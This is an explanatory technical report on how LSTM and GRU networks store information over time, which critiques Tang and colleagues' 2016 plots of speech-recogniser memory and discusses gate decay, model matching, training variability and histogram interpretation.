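# How LSTM and GRU networks store information, and what plots of their hidden states can show

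## How LSTM and GRU units hold information over time

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector, its state, from each step to the next. At every step, it uses the same weights to compute a new state from the current input and the old state. An early input can affect a later output only through this state. Each coordinate of the vector is a unit, and a layer typically has a few hundred units.

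In speech recognition, each step is a frame, a short slice of audio represented by a few dozen numbers, such as the energy in different frequency bands. Frames are usually taken every 10 milliseconds. At that rate, a second of speech has 100 frames, so the network must keep information for tens of updates to connect the end of a long vowel with its beginning.

Two designs for holding information over time became standard. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both use gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a value the network keeps, writes or passes on.

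In 2026, LSTMs and GRUs trail in language modelling behind Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back over stored past inputs. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap largely to the small size of the older networks' state. Among the successors to LSTM and GRU, minGRU and minLSTM compute their gates from the current input alone, Mamba makes the update linear in the state, and xLSTM adds exponential gates and matrix-shaped memory. Recurrent layers are also back in use alongside attention. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) describes language models in which 80% of the layers are recurrent. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained adapted LSTMs and GRUs of 7 billion parameters that predict text about as well as Transformers of similar size.

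### What Tang and colleagues concluded

Tang, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition*, trained both kinds of network to recognise speech and plotted their memory values. Most LSTM values lay near zero, with some very large ones, while GRU values clustered near −1 and +1. They took this to mean that an LSTM represents information through a few strongly active cells and that information in a GRU is "more distributed". They then plotted the whole state as a path over time with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. The LSTM path was much smoother, which they interpreted as longer memory. When they inserted a segment of noise into the audio, it affected some LSTM cells almost until the end of the utterance, but affected the GRU for only a few frames. In their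 view, the LSTM's longer memory makes it more sensitive to noise, and the GRU's shorter memory may suit speech, where a phone (a single speech sound) typically lasts no more than 50 frames.

Some of this could follow from the equations alone, before any training, so the equations come first.

### The LSTM update

The simplest recurrent layer has no gates:

$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at frame $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of constants called biases, and tanh maps any number into the range −1 to 1. This layer overwrites its whole state at every frame, so an old value survives only if multiplication by $U$ and the tanh function happen to reproduce it. During training, the correction signal from a late error travels back through the same chain of multiplications and usually shrinks towards zero. This is called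 the vanishing gradient problem, and gates were introduced to address it.

An LSTM keeps two vectors. The cell state $c$ is its internal memory, and the hidden state $h$ is what it passes on:

$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(U_c h_{t-1} + W_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$c_t = c_{t-1} \odot f_t + \tilde{c}_t \odot i_t$$
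$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors unit by unit, so each unit has its own gate values at every frame.

The forget gate $f$ multiplies the old cell value, so despite the gate's name, the cell keeps its whole value when $f=1$ and loses it when $f=0$. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}$, the newly computed content, goes into the cell. The cell therefore holds its value unchanged when $f=1$ and $i=0$, replaces it with the candidate when $f=0$ and $i=1$, and adds the candidate to it when both gates are 1.

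The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell state reaches the rest of the network. When $o$ is near 0, the cell can hold a large value while the hidden state $h$ stays near 0, so a plot of $h$ will not show that value.

Tang and colleagues used a variant with peephole connections, in which each unit's gates also read that unit's own cell value.

### The GRU update, and three ways of writing it

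A GRU has one vector, $h$, which is both the memory and the output:

$$z_t = \sigma(U_z h_{t-1} + W_z x_t + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(U_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t + b_r)$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W_h x_t + b_h)$$
$$h_t = h_{t-1} \odot z_t + \tilde{h}_t \odot (1 - z_t)$$

The update gate $z$ sets how much of the old value stays, and $1 - z$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde{h}$ comes in. The reset gate $r$ acts earlier, when the candidate is computed. When $r$ is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input, as though the sequence had just begun. If $z$ is 1, the old value survives whatever $r$ is, so a low $r$ does not erase it by itself.

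The forget gate $f$ in an LSTM and the update gate $z$ in a GRU are both the weight on a unit's old value, so the term "retention factor" can refer to either.

Papers use two opposite conventions for $z$. The form above is the one Cho and colleagues published. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) put $1-z$ on the old value and $z$ on the candidate in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, as do Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*. The choice doesn't affect what the network can compute, but it turns a plot of gate values upside down. In the first layer of a GRU trained on text, Karpathy and colleagues found update gates that were almost never near 0, and took this as a sign that the layer barely used its previous state. A reader who assumed the other convention would conclude from the same values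 that the layer hardly ever discards its state.

Tang and colleagues write the GRU in LSTM symbols. Their $c$ is the GRU's state, their $f$ is this report's $z$, and their $i$ is $1-z$. Their $o$ is the reset gate, which controls what goes into the candidate before the update. It has little in common with an LSTM's output gate, which controls what leaves the unit after the update. Unlike an LSTM, a GRU exposes its full state to the rest of the network, as Chung and colleagues pointed out when they first compared the two designs.

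### The range of values each unit can reach

A GRU unit that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. Suppose $|h_{t-1}| < 1$. The candidate comes out of a tanh, so $|\tilde{h}_t| < 1$ as well, and the two weights $z_t$ and $1-z_t$ are positive and add up to 1. Therefore

$$|h_t| \le z_t |h_{t-1}| + (1-z_t)|\tilde{h}_t| < z_t + (1-z_t) = 1.$$

The new value is a weighted average of two numbers inside the range, so it also lies inside the range. This holds at every frame because networks normally start from a state of zero.

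The LSTM's two weights have no such tie. Both can be close to 1 at once, and then the cell adds instead of averaging:

$$|c_t| \le f_t|c_{t-1}| + i_t|\tilde{c}_t| < |c_{t-1}| + 1$$

A cell's value can grow by up to 1 per frame, so after a second of speech (100 frames) it could in principle be just under 100. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) showed in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that trained LSTMs use this growth to count. They also noted that LSTMs lose this ability if $i$ is forced to equal $1 - f$, which turns the update back into an average. In practice, a forget gate somewhat below 1 also limits the cell's value. If $f$ stays constant, the value cannot exceed $1/(1-f)$, which is 50 for $f = 0.98$, 10 for $f = 0.9$ and 2 for $f = 0.5$.

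The LSTM's hidden state stays between −1 and 1 because of the final tanh, but its cell state has no fixed limit. A GRU's state can never exceed 1. Tang and colleagues plotted LSTM cell states beside GRU states. In such a comparison, large values appear only on the LSTM side, because a GRU could not produce them whatever it had learned.

Because a GRU uses the same gate, $z$, to keep old information and write new information, a unit with $z$ at 0.98 admits only 2% of each new candidate. To record a brief event and then hold it, the unit has to lower $z$ for about a frame and then raise it again. An LSTM cell has separate gates for keeping and writing, so it can hold $f$ at 0.98 and still write the event at full strength by opening $i$.

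### How fast a stored value fades

Suppose a unit holds some value, nothing new arrives, and the retention factor stays at a constant $f$. Each frame multiplies the value by $f$, so after $k$ frames a share $f^k$ remains. The value halves when $f^k = 0.5$, which gives

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln f}.$$

The same formula holds for a GRU with $z$ in place of $f$, if the candidate stays at zero.

| Retention factor | Frames until the value halves | Time at 10 ms per frame | Share left after 50 frames |
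|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 ms | practically none |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 66 ms | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | 34 | 340 ms | 36% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 690 ms | 61% |

The last column uses 50 frames, which Tang and colleagues gave as the upper end for the length of a typical phone. A unit with a gate value of 0.9 has lost nearly everything by then, while a unit at 0.98 has kept about a third. Differences matter most near the top of the scale. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the half-life, but the two values would be hard to tell apart on a plot of gate values from 0 to 1.

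Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, derived this decay for LSTMs and expressed it as a time constant, $T = -1/\ln f$, the number of frames in which a value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. With no input, and ignoring the hidden state's influence, the forget gate depends only on its bias. A bias of 0 gives $f = 0.5$, and a bias of about 3.9 gives 0.98. They then fixed the biases of a language model in advance, so that most units in its middle layer had time constants below 20 words and the rest ranged into the thousands. The model predicted text better than an ordinary LSTM, with the largest gains on rare words, which is decent evidence that the calculation captures something real about trained networks. Because units in the same layer can have very different time constants, an LSTM has no single memory length.

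In practice, gate values change over time, so the share of a stored value that survives is the product of the retention factors at each step. For example, a gate that is 1 for 49 frames and 0 for one has an average of 0.98. A constant gate at 0.98 would give a half-life of 34 frames, but this gate preserves the value fully until it closes, then erases it at once. Mahto and colleagues estimate time constants from average gate values, which is reasonable for gates that stay near one level but poor for gates that switch.

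Units with the same retention factor can keep a value visible for quite different lengths of time, because the size of the stored value also matters. An LSTM cell that starts at 10 with $f = 0.9$ falls to about 1 after 22 frames. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the hidden state still shows most of its original strength if the output gate is open. A GRU unit that starts near 1 with the same retention factor falls to about 0.1 over the same period.

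### What the decay calculation leaves out

All of this follows one route through the network, from a unit's old value straight to its new value. There are others, because the gates and the candidate also depend on the previous state. Danieli and colleagues wrote out how a small change in the old GRU state changes the new one. In the notation used here, their expression is

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = \mathrm{diag}(z_t) + \mathrm{diag}\big((h_{t-1}-\tilde{h}_t)\odot z_t\odot(1-z_t)\big)\,U_z + \mathrm{diag}\big((1-z_t)\odot(1-\tilde{h}_t^2)\big)\,U_h\,R_t,$$

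where diag turns a vector into a diagonal matrix and $R_t = \mathrm{diag}(r_t) + \mathrm{diag}(h_{t-1}\odot r_t\odot(1-r_t))\,U_r$ collects the effect of the reset gate. The decay calculation uses $\mathrm{diag}(z_t)$ and drops everything else. The term with $U_z$ is the old state acting on the update gate. The term with $U_h$ is the old state acting on the candidate, and through it information can pass from one unit to another and come back later.

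A GRU unit can hold information even when its retention factor is zero. This is the case when $z = 0$ and $r = 1$, which turns the GRU into the ungated network from above. A single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input then follows $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$. It settles at about 0.96 if it starts at 0.5, and at about −0.96 if it starts at −0.5. The unit therefore holds one bit indefinitely, although the formula gives it a half-life of zero.

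Trained networks do something similar. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) analysed networks trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and found an approximate line attractor: a line of nearly stable states along which the network can store its running judgement. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) found the same structure in a GRU trained on a toy version of the task. Near each stable state, a small displacement in one direction was multiplied by almost exactly 1 at each step. This multiplier acts as a retention factor for that direction, and a factor of exactly 1 would mean no fading, so the GRU's design does not limit it to a short memory.

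However, *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews theoretical analyses by Ohno and Kumagai and by Can and colleagues in which the forget gate is still the main influence on the time scale, under more general conditions than the simple derivation assumes. The direct path therefore seems to give a sensible first estimate of how long a particular trained network holds information, but it cannot give an upper limit.

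For some newer networks, an estimate that counts only the direct path between states is exact. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removed the previous state from the gates and candidates of the GRU and LSTM to make minGRU and minLSTM, mainly so that training could run in parallel along the sequence. Without those dependencies, an earlier state can affect a later one only through the direct path.

Training may not find useful gate values. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, gave networks sequences whose label depended on one symbol at the beginning and one at the end, with filler between. On long sequences, GRUs and LSTMs both fell to about 50% accuracy, the score for working out half of the answer and guessing the rest. When 20% of the training examples had the two symbols close together near the end, both designs reached roughly 90% or more on the long sequences.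 The equations were the same in both conditions, so a measurement of memory applies to a particular network trained on particular data, and only loosely to LSTMs or GRUs in general.

### Where information sits and how long it lasts

Tang and colleagues' account mixes claims about the place of information with claims about its duration, and the two need separate terms.

A localised code keeps a piece of information in one or a few units. If a single cell is high during vowels and low otherwise, the network has a localised code for vowels. A distributed code spreads the information over many units, so several must be read together to recover it. The distinction goes back at least to *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which contrasts using one computing element for each entity with representing each entity as a pattern over many elements, each of which helps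 represent many entities. Both terms apply to a particular piece of information, so the same layer can have a localised code for silence and a distributed one for the speaker's identity.

Memory span is how many frames ago an input can have occurred and still be recoverable from the state or affect the output. These two criteria can give different spans, because an LSTM cell with a closed output gate may hold information that is fully recoverable but does not yet affect the output, and may never do so.

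Information can be stored in one unit or spread across many, and either kind of storage can be brief or long-lasting. A single LSTM cell with its forget gate at 0.98 holds information for many time steps, but the same cell with the gate at 0.5 loses it within a few. A line attractor that runs diagonally through state space, with every unit contributing a little, can preserve a judgement about a text until the text ends.

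Rotating the state vector also shows that how long a network keeps information does not depend on where it is stored. Multiplying the state at every frame by the same rotation matrix spreads information that was in one unit over many. The rotation can be undone, so everything that was recoverable from the state is still recoverable, for just as many frames. The choice of axes therefore affects where information is located but not how long it can be recovered. A plot of individual units can help show where a network keeps something without settling how long it keeps it, and evidence of a long memory does not establish whether one cell holds it or five hundred.

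## Training a comparable pair and choosing what to record

To compare how an LSTM and a GRU store information, a researcher has to train one of each and decide how large to make them, how well they must perform and which internal values to save. Each decision can create or remove differences in the plots. The experiment by Tang and colleagues is a useful example because their choices were fairly typical.

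### The speech recognisers

Tang and colleagues used the Wall Street Journal corpus, recordings of people reading newspaper text aloud, with 37,318 utterances for training and 1,049 for testing. They described each frame by its energy in 40 frequency bands. The network received each frame together with the two before it and the two after it, so it took in 200 numbers at a time. It had 1, 2, 4 or 6 recurrent layers of 512 units each, and a final layer that scored 3,377 classes of speech sound for every frame. These classes came from an older type of recogniser. They trained the networks with Kaldi, a speech recognition toolkit, and largely followed its standard recipe for this corpus.

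Each input spans five frames, so a sound from two frames ago is still part of the current input, and the network can respond to it without remembering anything. Neighbouring inputs also share four of their five frames, so the input changes gradually. A state computed from it will tend to change gradually too, whatever the gates do.

A search program produces a transcript by combining the network's scores with those of a language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. This rate measures the recurrent network only indirectly, because the language model can correct the network's mistakes or add its own. desh2608 (2020) ran a ready-made Kaldi recogniser on two of the three sets that make up the test data. Rescoring its output with a stronger language model cut the error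 rate from 14.22% to 11.79% on one set and from 11.73% to 9.75% on the other, with no change to the network that processed the audio.

Tang and colleagues reported these error rates in 2016. The last column converts each gap into words, using the estimate explained below.

| Recurrent layers | LSTM | GRU | Gap in points | Gap in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.96% | 10.76% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 2 | 9.97% | 9.47% | 0.50 | 87 |
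| 4 | 9.67% | 9.32% | 0.35 | 61 |
| 6 | 9.47% | 9.32% | 0.15 | 26 |

For comparison, desh2608 gives about 6.9% for a Kaldi model trained on the same corpus and tested on the same two sets.

### Whether the gap exceeds chance

The test data combine three sets, dev93, eval92 and eval93. *End-to-End Speech Recognition with High-Frame-Rate Features Extraction* (2019) lists 503 utterances in dev93 and 333 in eval92, which leaves 213 for eval93. The scoring output from desh2608 shows 8,234 words in dev93 and 5,643 in eval92, an average of 16.6 words per utterance. If the eval93 utterances are about as long, the whole test has roughly 17,400 words. The six-layer LSTM would then have made about 1,650 errors and the six-layer GRU about 1,620, a difference of about 26 words before rounding.

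A different set of test sentences could easily erase a gap of 26 words. Only errors that one network made and the other avoided contribute to the gap. If there are $D$ such errors, each equally likely to come from either network, the difference between the two error totals has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{D}$. For 26 words to amount to two standard deviations, $D$ could be at most about 170, which would require the networks to share some 94% of their errors. That seems unlikely for two separately trained networks of different designs. The two-layer gap of 87 words is more convincing, because it would amount to two standard deviations if the networks shared a little over 40% of their errors.

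This calculation generously treats errors as independent, although they cluster by speaker. The eval93 set comes from tests run by NIST, the US standards institute, whose *November 1993 ARPA Continuous Speech Recognition Hub and Spoke Benchmark Tests* (1994) specifies only ten speakers with 20 utterances each for the main tests. In *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues found that three of the ten had unusually high error rates. Those three spoke at 165 to 175 words per minute, against roughly 115 to 145 for the others. Many differences between the competing systems were too small to be significant, and the report noted that larger test sets would have been more informative. One fast speaker contributes about 350 words to eval93, so a network could gain 26 words by coping somewhat better with that speaker alone.

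Training normally starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so the same recipe produces a different network each time. Tang and colleagues give one error rate per configuration and report no repeated runs, so the size of this variation is unknown, but Kaldi's records give a rough idea of it. In *Update several results for reproducibility*, Na replaced the published results for several recipes with new ones. One neural network's phone error rate went from 10.27% to 10.38%, and its word error rate on a harder task went from 23.57% to 23.68%. Older, non-neural models on another corpus had much higher error rates, which often changed by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Some scoring settings also changed, so not all of these differences come from random variation in training. Still, it seems that a second run could reverse a difference of 0.15 points.

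The GRU had the lower error rate at all four depths, which is stronger evidence in its favor than the six-layer gap alone. But if the designs were equally good and each depth were an independent coin toss, one of them would win all four about one time in eight. The results are therefore weak evidence that the GRU was slightly better on this test. The similar error rates are useful for a study of memory because they show that both designs had learned the task to a similar standard.

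### Equal width, equal size and equal accuracy

Giving both networks 512 units per layer makes them equally wide, but the LSTM is larger. An LSTM layer computes three gates and a candidate, and a GRU layer computes two gates and a candidate, each with its own weight matrices. With $n$ units and $d$ inputs, and leaving out the small bias and peephole terms, the numbers of weights are

$$\text{LSTM: } 4(n^2 + nd) \qquad \text{GRU: } 3(n^2 + nd).$$

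A layer with 512 units and 512 inputs has 2.10 million weights as an LSTM and 1.57 million as a GRU, so the LSTM has a third more. The ratio is the same in the much smaller networks that Fan and colleagues trained, where a 10-unit recurrent layer has 800 parameters as an LSTM and 600 as a GRU.

To match the parameter count of a 512-unit LSTM, a GRU needs about $512\sqrt{4/3} \approx 591$ units per layer, if all its layers widen together. The plots of the two networks then show different numbers of units. If both networks instead have 512 units per layer, their amounts of memory still differ, because each LSTM layer carries both $c$ and $h$ from frame to frame, 1,024 numbers in all, while each GRU layer carries 512.

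Matching by accuracy gives another pair, the six-layer LSTM and the two-layer GRU, which both have an error rate of 9.47% in the results above. However, the LSTM's recurrent layers have about 12 million weights and the GRU's about 2.7 million. It is also unclear which LSTM layer to compare with which GRU layer, and the choice matters because Tang and colleagues found that GRU paths became smoother in higher layers. Giving both networks the same depth and varying their width would be a cleaner way to match accuracy.

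The paper's path plots show four layers for each design, so they probably come from the LSTM with a 9.67% error rate and the GRU with a 9.32% error rate. These two networks have the same width and depth, but the LSTM has more parameters.

Each kind of matching suits a different question:

- Equal width shows what happens when an engineer swaps one kind of unit for the other and leaves the rest alone.
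- Equal size shows which design makes better use of a given number of weights.
- Equal accuracy shows whether two networks that do the job equally well store information differently.

Matching performance on the task is closest to what the memory plots are meant to show, because otherwise a difference between the plots may only mean that one network has learned the task better. Stopping the better network's training early is a poor way to match performance, because its gates may still be changing. Training each design at several widths and checking whether the difference appears under all three kinds of matching is safer. If it appears only at equal width, the LSTM's extra weights may explain it.

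### Cell state or hidden state

An LSTM has two state vectors to plot, and a GRU has only one. Tang and colleagues compared the LSTM's cell state $c$ with the GRU's state, which makes sense because each vector is its network's memory. But only the GRU's state is bounded and passed in full to the rest of the network, so differences in scale are partly due to the architectures.

Comparing $h$ with $h$ puts both designs on the same scale, but it hides whatever the LSTM's output gate withholds. A few values of $h = o\tanh(c)$ show how much can get lost:

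| Cell state $c$ | Output gate $o$ | Hidden state $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The output gate can also make a steady memory look unstable. Suppose a cell state stays at 3 for a hundred frames while its output gate alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 from one frame to the next. The hidden state then also alternates between about 0.1 and 0.9, so in a plot of $h$ the unit seems to forget immediately.

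In the LSTM that Tang and colleagues used, peephole connections let a cell's value affect what the cell keeps and writes, even when the output gate holds its hidden state close to zero.

Plotting $\tanh(c)$ is a reasonable compromise. It is the value the cell would pass on with its output gate fully open, and it has the same range as a GRU state. However, it hides differences among large values. A cell at 10 with a forget gate of 0.9 and nothing new coming in takes about 11 frames to fall to 3, and $\tanh(c)$ barely changes in that time. Rescaling each unit is another option, but it causes other problems when t-SNE is the next step.

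It is best to save both $c$ and $h$ and to label every plot with the one it shows. The standard LSTM layer in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, returns $h$ for every frame but $c$ only for the last, so plots of its output over time show $h$ by default. Getting $c$ for every frame requires running the network one frame at a time.

### Gates, inputs and an untrained copy

A flat line in a plot of one unit can come from two different processes. With $f = 1$ and $i = 0$, an LSTM cell holds an old value. With $f = 0$ and $i = 1$, it replaces its value at every frame, but the line is still flat if the candidate stays the same, as it might during a long silence. In the second case the cell keeps nothing from earlier frames, and only the gate values distinguish it from the first. In a GRU, the value of $z$ distinguishes the same two cases.

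Saving the gates and candidates also allows a simple check. Putting each frame's saved values into the update equation should reproduce the next saved state. If it doesn't, the usual causes are a swapped convention for $z$ or an array that is off by one frame.

Storage is manageable. If a researcher saves $c$, $h$, the three gates and the candidate, a four-layer LSTM with 512 units per layer produces 12,288 numbers per frame. At four bytes per number and 100 frames per second, that is about 5 megabytes per second of speech. Utterances of 17 words last about 7 seconds at 140 words per minute, so all 1,049 utterances would take up just under 40 gigabytes.

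The inputs should be recorded too, because overlapping windows of speech are already smooth. If the inputs look as smooth as the state when plotted, the state's smoothness is weak evidence of memory.

The other useful control is an untrained network of the same design, with its initial random weights, processing the same audio. Patterns in its state come from the equations, the starting weights or the input, not from training. Starting weights can differ between designs. Gate biases near zero give retention factors near 0.5, with a half-life of about one frame. Some LSTM recipes start the forget gate's bias at 1 instead, which gives about 0.73 and a half-life of just over two frames, so the LSTM retains information slightly longer even before training.

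### How much depends on the training run

Even a carefully matched pair shows only what two particular networks learned. Fan and colleagues, whose October 2026 experiment was cited earlier for its accuracy results, also looked inside networks that used the same equations but had learned very different things.

Their task is a version of XOR, the logical operation that checks whether two values differ, with the values separated in time. Each sequence contains two informative symbols, either both from the group {0, 1} or both from {2, 3}, and filler everywhere else. The network has to output which group the symbols came from and whether they were equal, which makes four possible answers. In the long examples, the informative symbols are at the two ends of the sequence. In the short examples, both are within the last ten positions of an equally long sequence. The test set contains only long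 examples.

The accuracies given earlier for GRUs and LSTMs, about 50% without short examples and 90% or better with them, are averages. Each sequence length and training condition had 25 networks of each design, one for each pairing of five random starting points with five random datasets. When sequences were short, every design learned the task even without shorter examples to train on. On long sequences, an ungated network trained with short examples stayed near 50%, although it had 24 units and the gated networks had 10. In these experiments, learning the task on long sequences therefore required both gates and short training examples.

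The explanation lies in how a gate learns. Let $L$ be the error at the end of the sequence and $\delta_t = \partial L/\partial h_t$ the correction signal that reaches the state at step $t$. For one GRU unit, with the gate's other inputs held fixed,

$$\text{signal to the gate} = \delta_t \times (\text{old value} - \text{candidate}).$$

The bracket is the difference between keeping the old value and writing the new one, and $\delta_t$ indicates which would have reduced the error. But $\delta_t$ has to travel back through every later update, and it shrinks unless the gates already preserve information. This makes it hard to learn such gates from long examples. Short examples help because the signal travels back only a few steps, and what the network learns from them carries over to longer examples because the same weights compute the gates at every position.

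Fan and colleagues followed two GRUs on sequences of 100 symbols, using a simpler version of the task with one group and two answers, where guessing gives 50%. The GRU trained only on long examples reached about 70% on its training data but stayed near 50% on new sequences, which suggests it was memorising. The largest correction signals recorded at its early positions were around $10^{-12}$. The other GRU, trained with 40% short examples, at first improved only on its training data. Its accuracy on new long sequences then rose quickly to 100% around the 55th to 60th pass through the data. The largest signals at its early positions had reached $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$.

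Every three passes, they also averaged the update gate $z$ over all units, separately for filler and for each informative symbol. In the successful GRU, $z$ became higher on filler and lower on informative symbols, so the network kept its state through the filler and updated it when an informative symbol arrived. In the failed GRU, the averages did not clearly separate. The two networks also differed in the size of the state change from one step to the next, $\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert$. It grew for all symbols in the failed network. In the successful one, the change on filler rose at first and then fell sharply around the time the network solved the task.

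The failed and successful GRUs had the same equations and the same number of units. Someone who plotted only the failed network could have concluded that GRU memories are unstable and short-lived, while plotting only the successful one could have led to the opposite conclusion.

A pair of LSTMs showed a similar contrast, and in the successful one the forget gate rose on filler. Fan and colleagues point out that a high average forget gate does not show that the state is preserved, because the input gate and the candidate also change the cell. Their measure of state change also has a weakness for LSTMs, because it uses $h$, which changes with the output gate even when the cell stays the same. The gate and state-change plots, unlike the accuracy results, come from individual runs, and the experiment did not test whether the gate patterns caused the success.

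The choice of training examples changed which designs performed best. On the two-answer task, when all the training examples were long, the scores of LSTM, minGRU and minLSTM approached 50% as sequences grew, while Mamba and xLSTM averaged above 80%, although some of their runs failed. When 40% of the training examples were short, minGRU and minLSTM scored 100% in every run at every length, and the LSTM scored 100% up to length 80 and roughly 85–95% beyond that.

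These are tiny networks on an artificial task, and the speech networks probably did not fail in this way. Speech is full of short dependencies, and error rates around 10% show that both designs had learned a good deal. But successful runs can also differ from each other, and Tang and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show by how much. Training five LSTMs and five GRUs would give 25 mixed pairs and 20 same-design pairs. If the mixed pairs differ clearly more than the same-design pairs, the design is a plausible cause. The comparison has to use summary measures, such as the distribution of values or the memory span, because units are numbered arbitrarily and unit 17 in one run does not correspond to unit 17 in another.

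## Plotting the distribution of unit values

The simplest way to plot a trained network's state is to draw a histogram for each unit. A researcher picks some units from a layer, runs the network on many utterances, saves each unit's value at every frame and counts how often each value occurs. The histogram shows the unit's range and its most common values. It doesn't show the order in which the values occurred or the values of other units at the same frame.

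Tang and colleagues randomly picked 50 of the 512 units in each layer and ran the networks on 500 utterances. The utterances last about 7 seconds each, so each histogram contains roughly 350,000 values, though far fewer are independent because neighbouring frames are so alike. The histograms include silent frames, so if a fifth of the frames are silent, a fifth of the values in each histogram come from silence.

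They published the histograms for the first and fourth layers. In the fourth layer, the LSTM values clustered less tightly near zero than in the first, and the GRU values clustered more clearly near −1 and +1. They inferred that a GRU encodes information in the contrast between the values of different units, while an LSTM relies on large values in some cells. They therefore called the GRU's information more distributed, and conjectured that this might make the GRU a more compact model with better parameter sharing.

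### Sampling, clipping and scale

Random sampling is a poor way to look for a few special cells. If five cells in a layer of 512 took very large values, a sample of 50 would miss all five about 60% of the time. Such a sample gives a fair idea of the typical unit, but the claim about LSTMs is about the exceptional ones, and plotting all 512 units takes little more work.

Before plotting, Tang and colleagues set LSTM values below −10 to −10 and those above 10 to 10. This keeps the plot readable, but a bar at its edge may combine very different values, so a cell that peaks at 11 looks the same as one that peaks at 90. Reporting each cell's original maximum and the share of its values beyond the limits would show the difference. Engineers who compress LSTMs have to deal with the same long tails. *Balanced Quantization* (2017) keeps the cell state in floating point because it is unbounded, unlike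 a GRU's state, and *On the quantization of recurrent neural networks* (2021) chooses the number format only after measuring the cell state's range on data.

The range of the axis also affects how the distribution looks. The update equation keeps a GRU's values between −1 and 1, so on an axis from −10 to 10 they would all fall in the middle tenth. On such a plot with wide bars, a GRU's values would also seem to concentrate near zero.

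The reverse can happen when LSTM values go through a tanh, as they do on the way to the hidden state. Suppose a cell's values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, so that their histogram has a single peak at zero. After the tanh, about 62% of the values lie beyond ±0.9 and only about 15% lie within 0.5 of zero. The new histogram has two peaks, near −1 and 1, like a GRU's. Whether this would happen to the real LSTM depends on how tightly its values cluster. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the tanh would change very little. Plotting $\tanh(c)$ beside the GRU's state would show whether it does happen, and without that plot it's hard to tell how much of the contrast between the two designs is due to scale.

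The equations only partly explain the GRU histograms, because they make values near ±1 possible but not inevitable. A GRU's state is a weighted average of past candidates, so it can exceed 0.95 only if some candidate did, which requires a tanh input above about 1.8. In an untrained GRU with small random weights, the inputs are rarely that large, and the state values stay near zero. The network therefore probably learned both the clustering near ±1 and its increase from the first layer to the fourth.

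### Large values that carry no information

A unit can be close to +1 because it switches between two levels or because it never moves. Only a unit that switches can distinguish one input from another. If a unit is near +1 in half the frames and near −1 in the rest, its sign can carry up to 1 bit per frame. If it is near +1 in 99% of frames, the limit falls to 0.08 bits. Separate histograms for each unit show this difference, but a histogram that pools all the units can hide it. A layer of switching units produces the same two peaks as a layer in which half the units are stuck near +1 and the other half near −1.

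The same caution applies to very large values in an LSTM. The best evidence comes from Transformers, where a few coordinates can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one and hardly change from one input to another, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) replaced these values at the layer where they first appeared and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among (lower is better). In LLaMA-2-7B, setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to about 8,977, while setting them to their average left it at 5.13. The model depended on the large values being present, but not on how they varied from text to text. In another model, Phi-4, setting them to zero raised perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23.

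LSTM cells may behave differently, since a Transformer has no gated memory of this kind. But the result shows that the size of a unit's value is a poor guide to how much information it carries. For example, a cell that stays at 8 throughout every utterance would stand out in the histograms of Tang and colleagues but carry no information about the speech. Another cell could indicate every vowel while only moving between −0.2 and 0.2.

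### Rarely active cells and few active cells

Even if the large LSTM values carry information, the histograms don't show that only a few cells are strongly active at once, because each histogram shows one cell's values over time.

If ten cells are each at 10 in a tenth of the frames and at 0 in the rest, they could be active one after another, with exactly one active in every frame, or all active in the same frames. Each cell's histogram would be the same in both cases.

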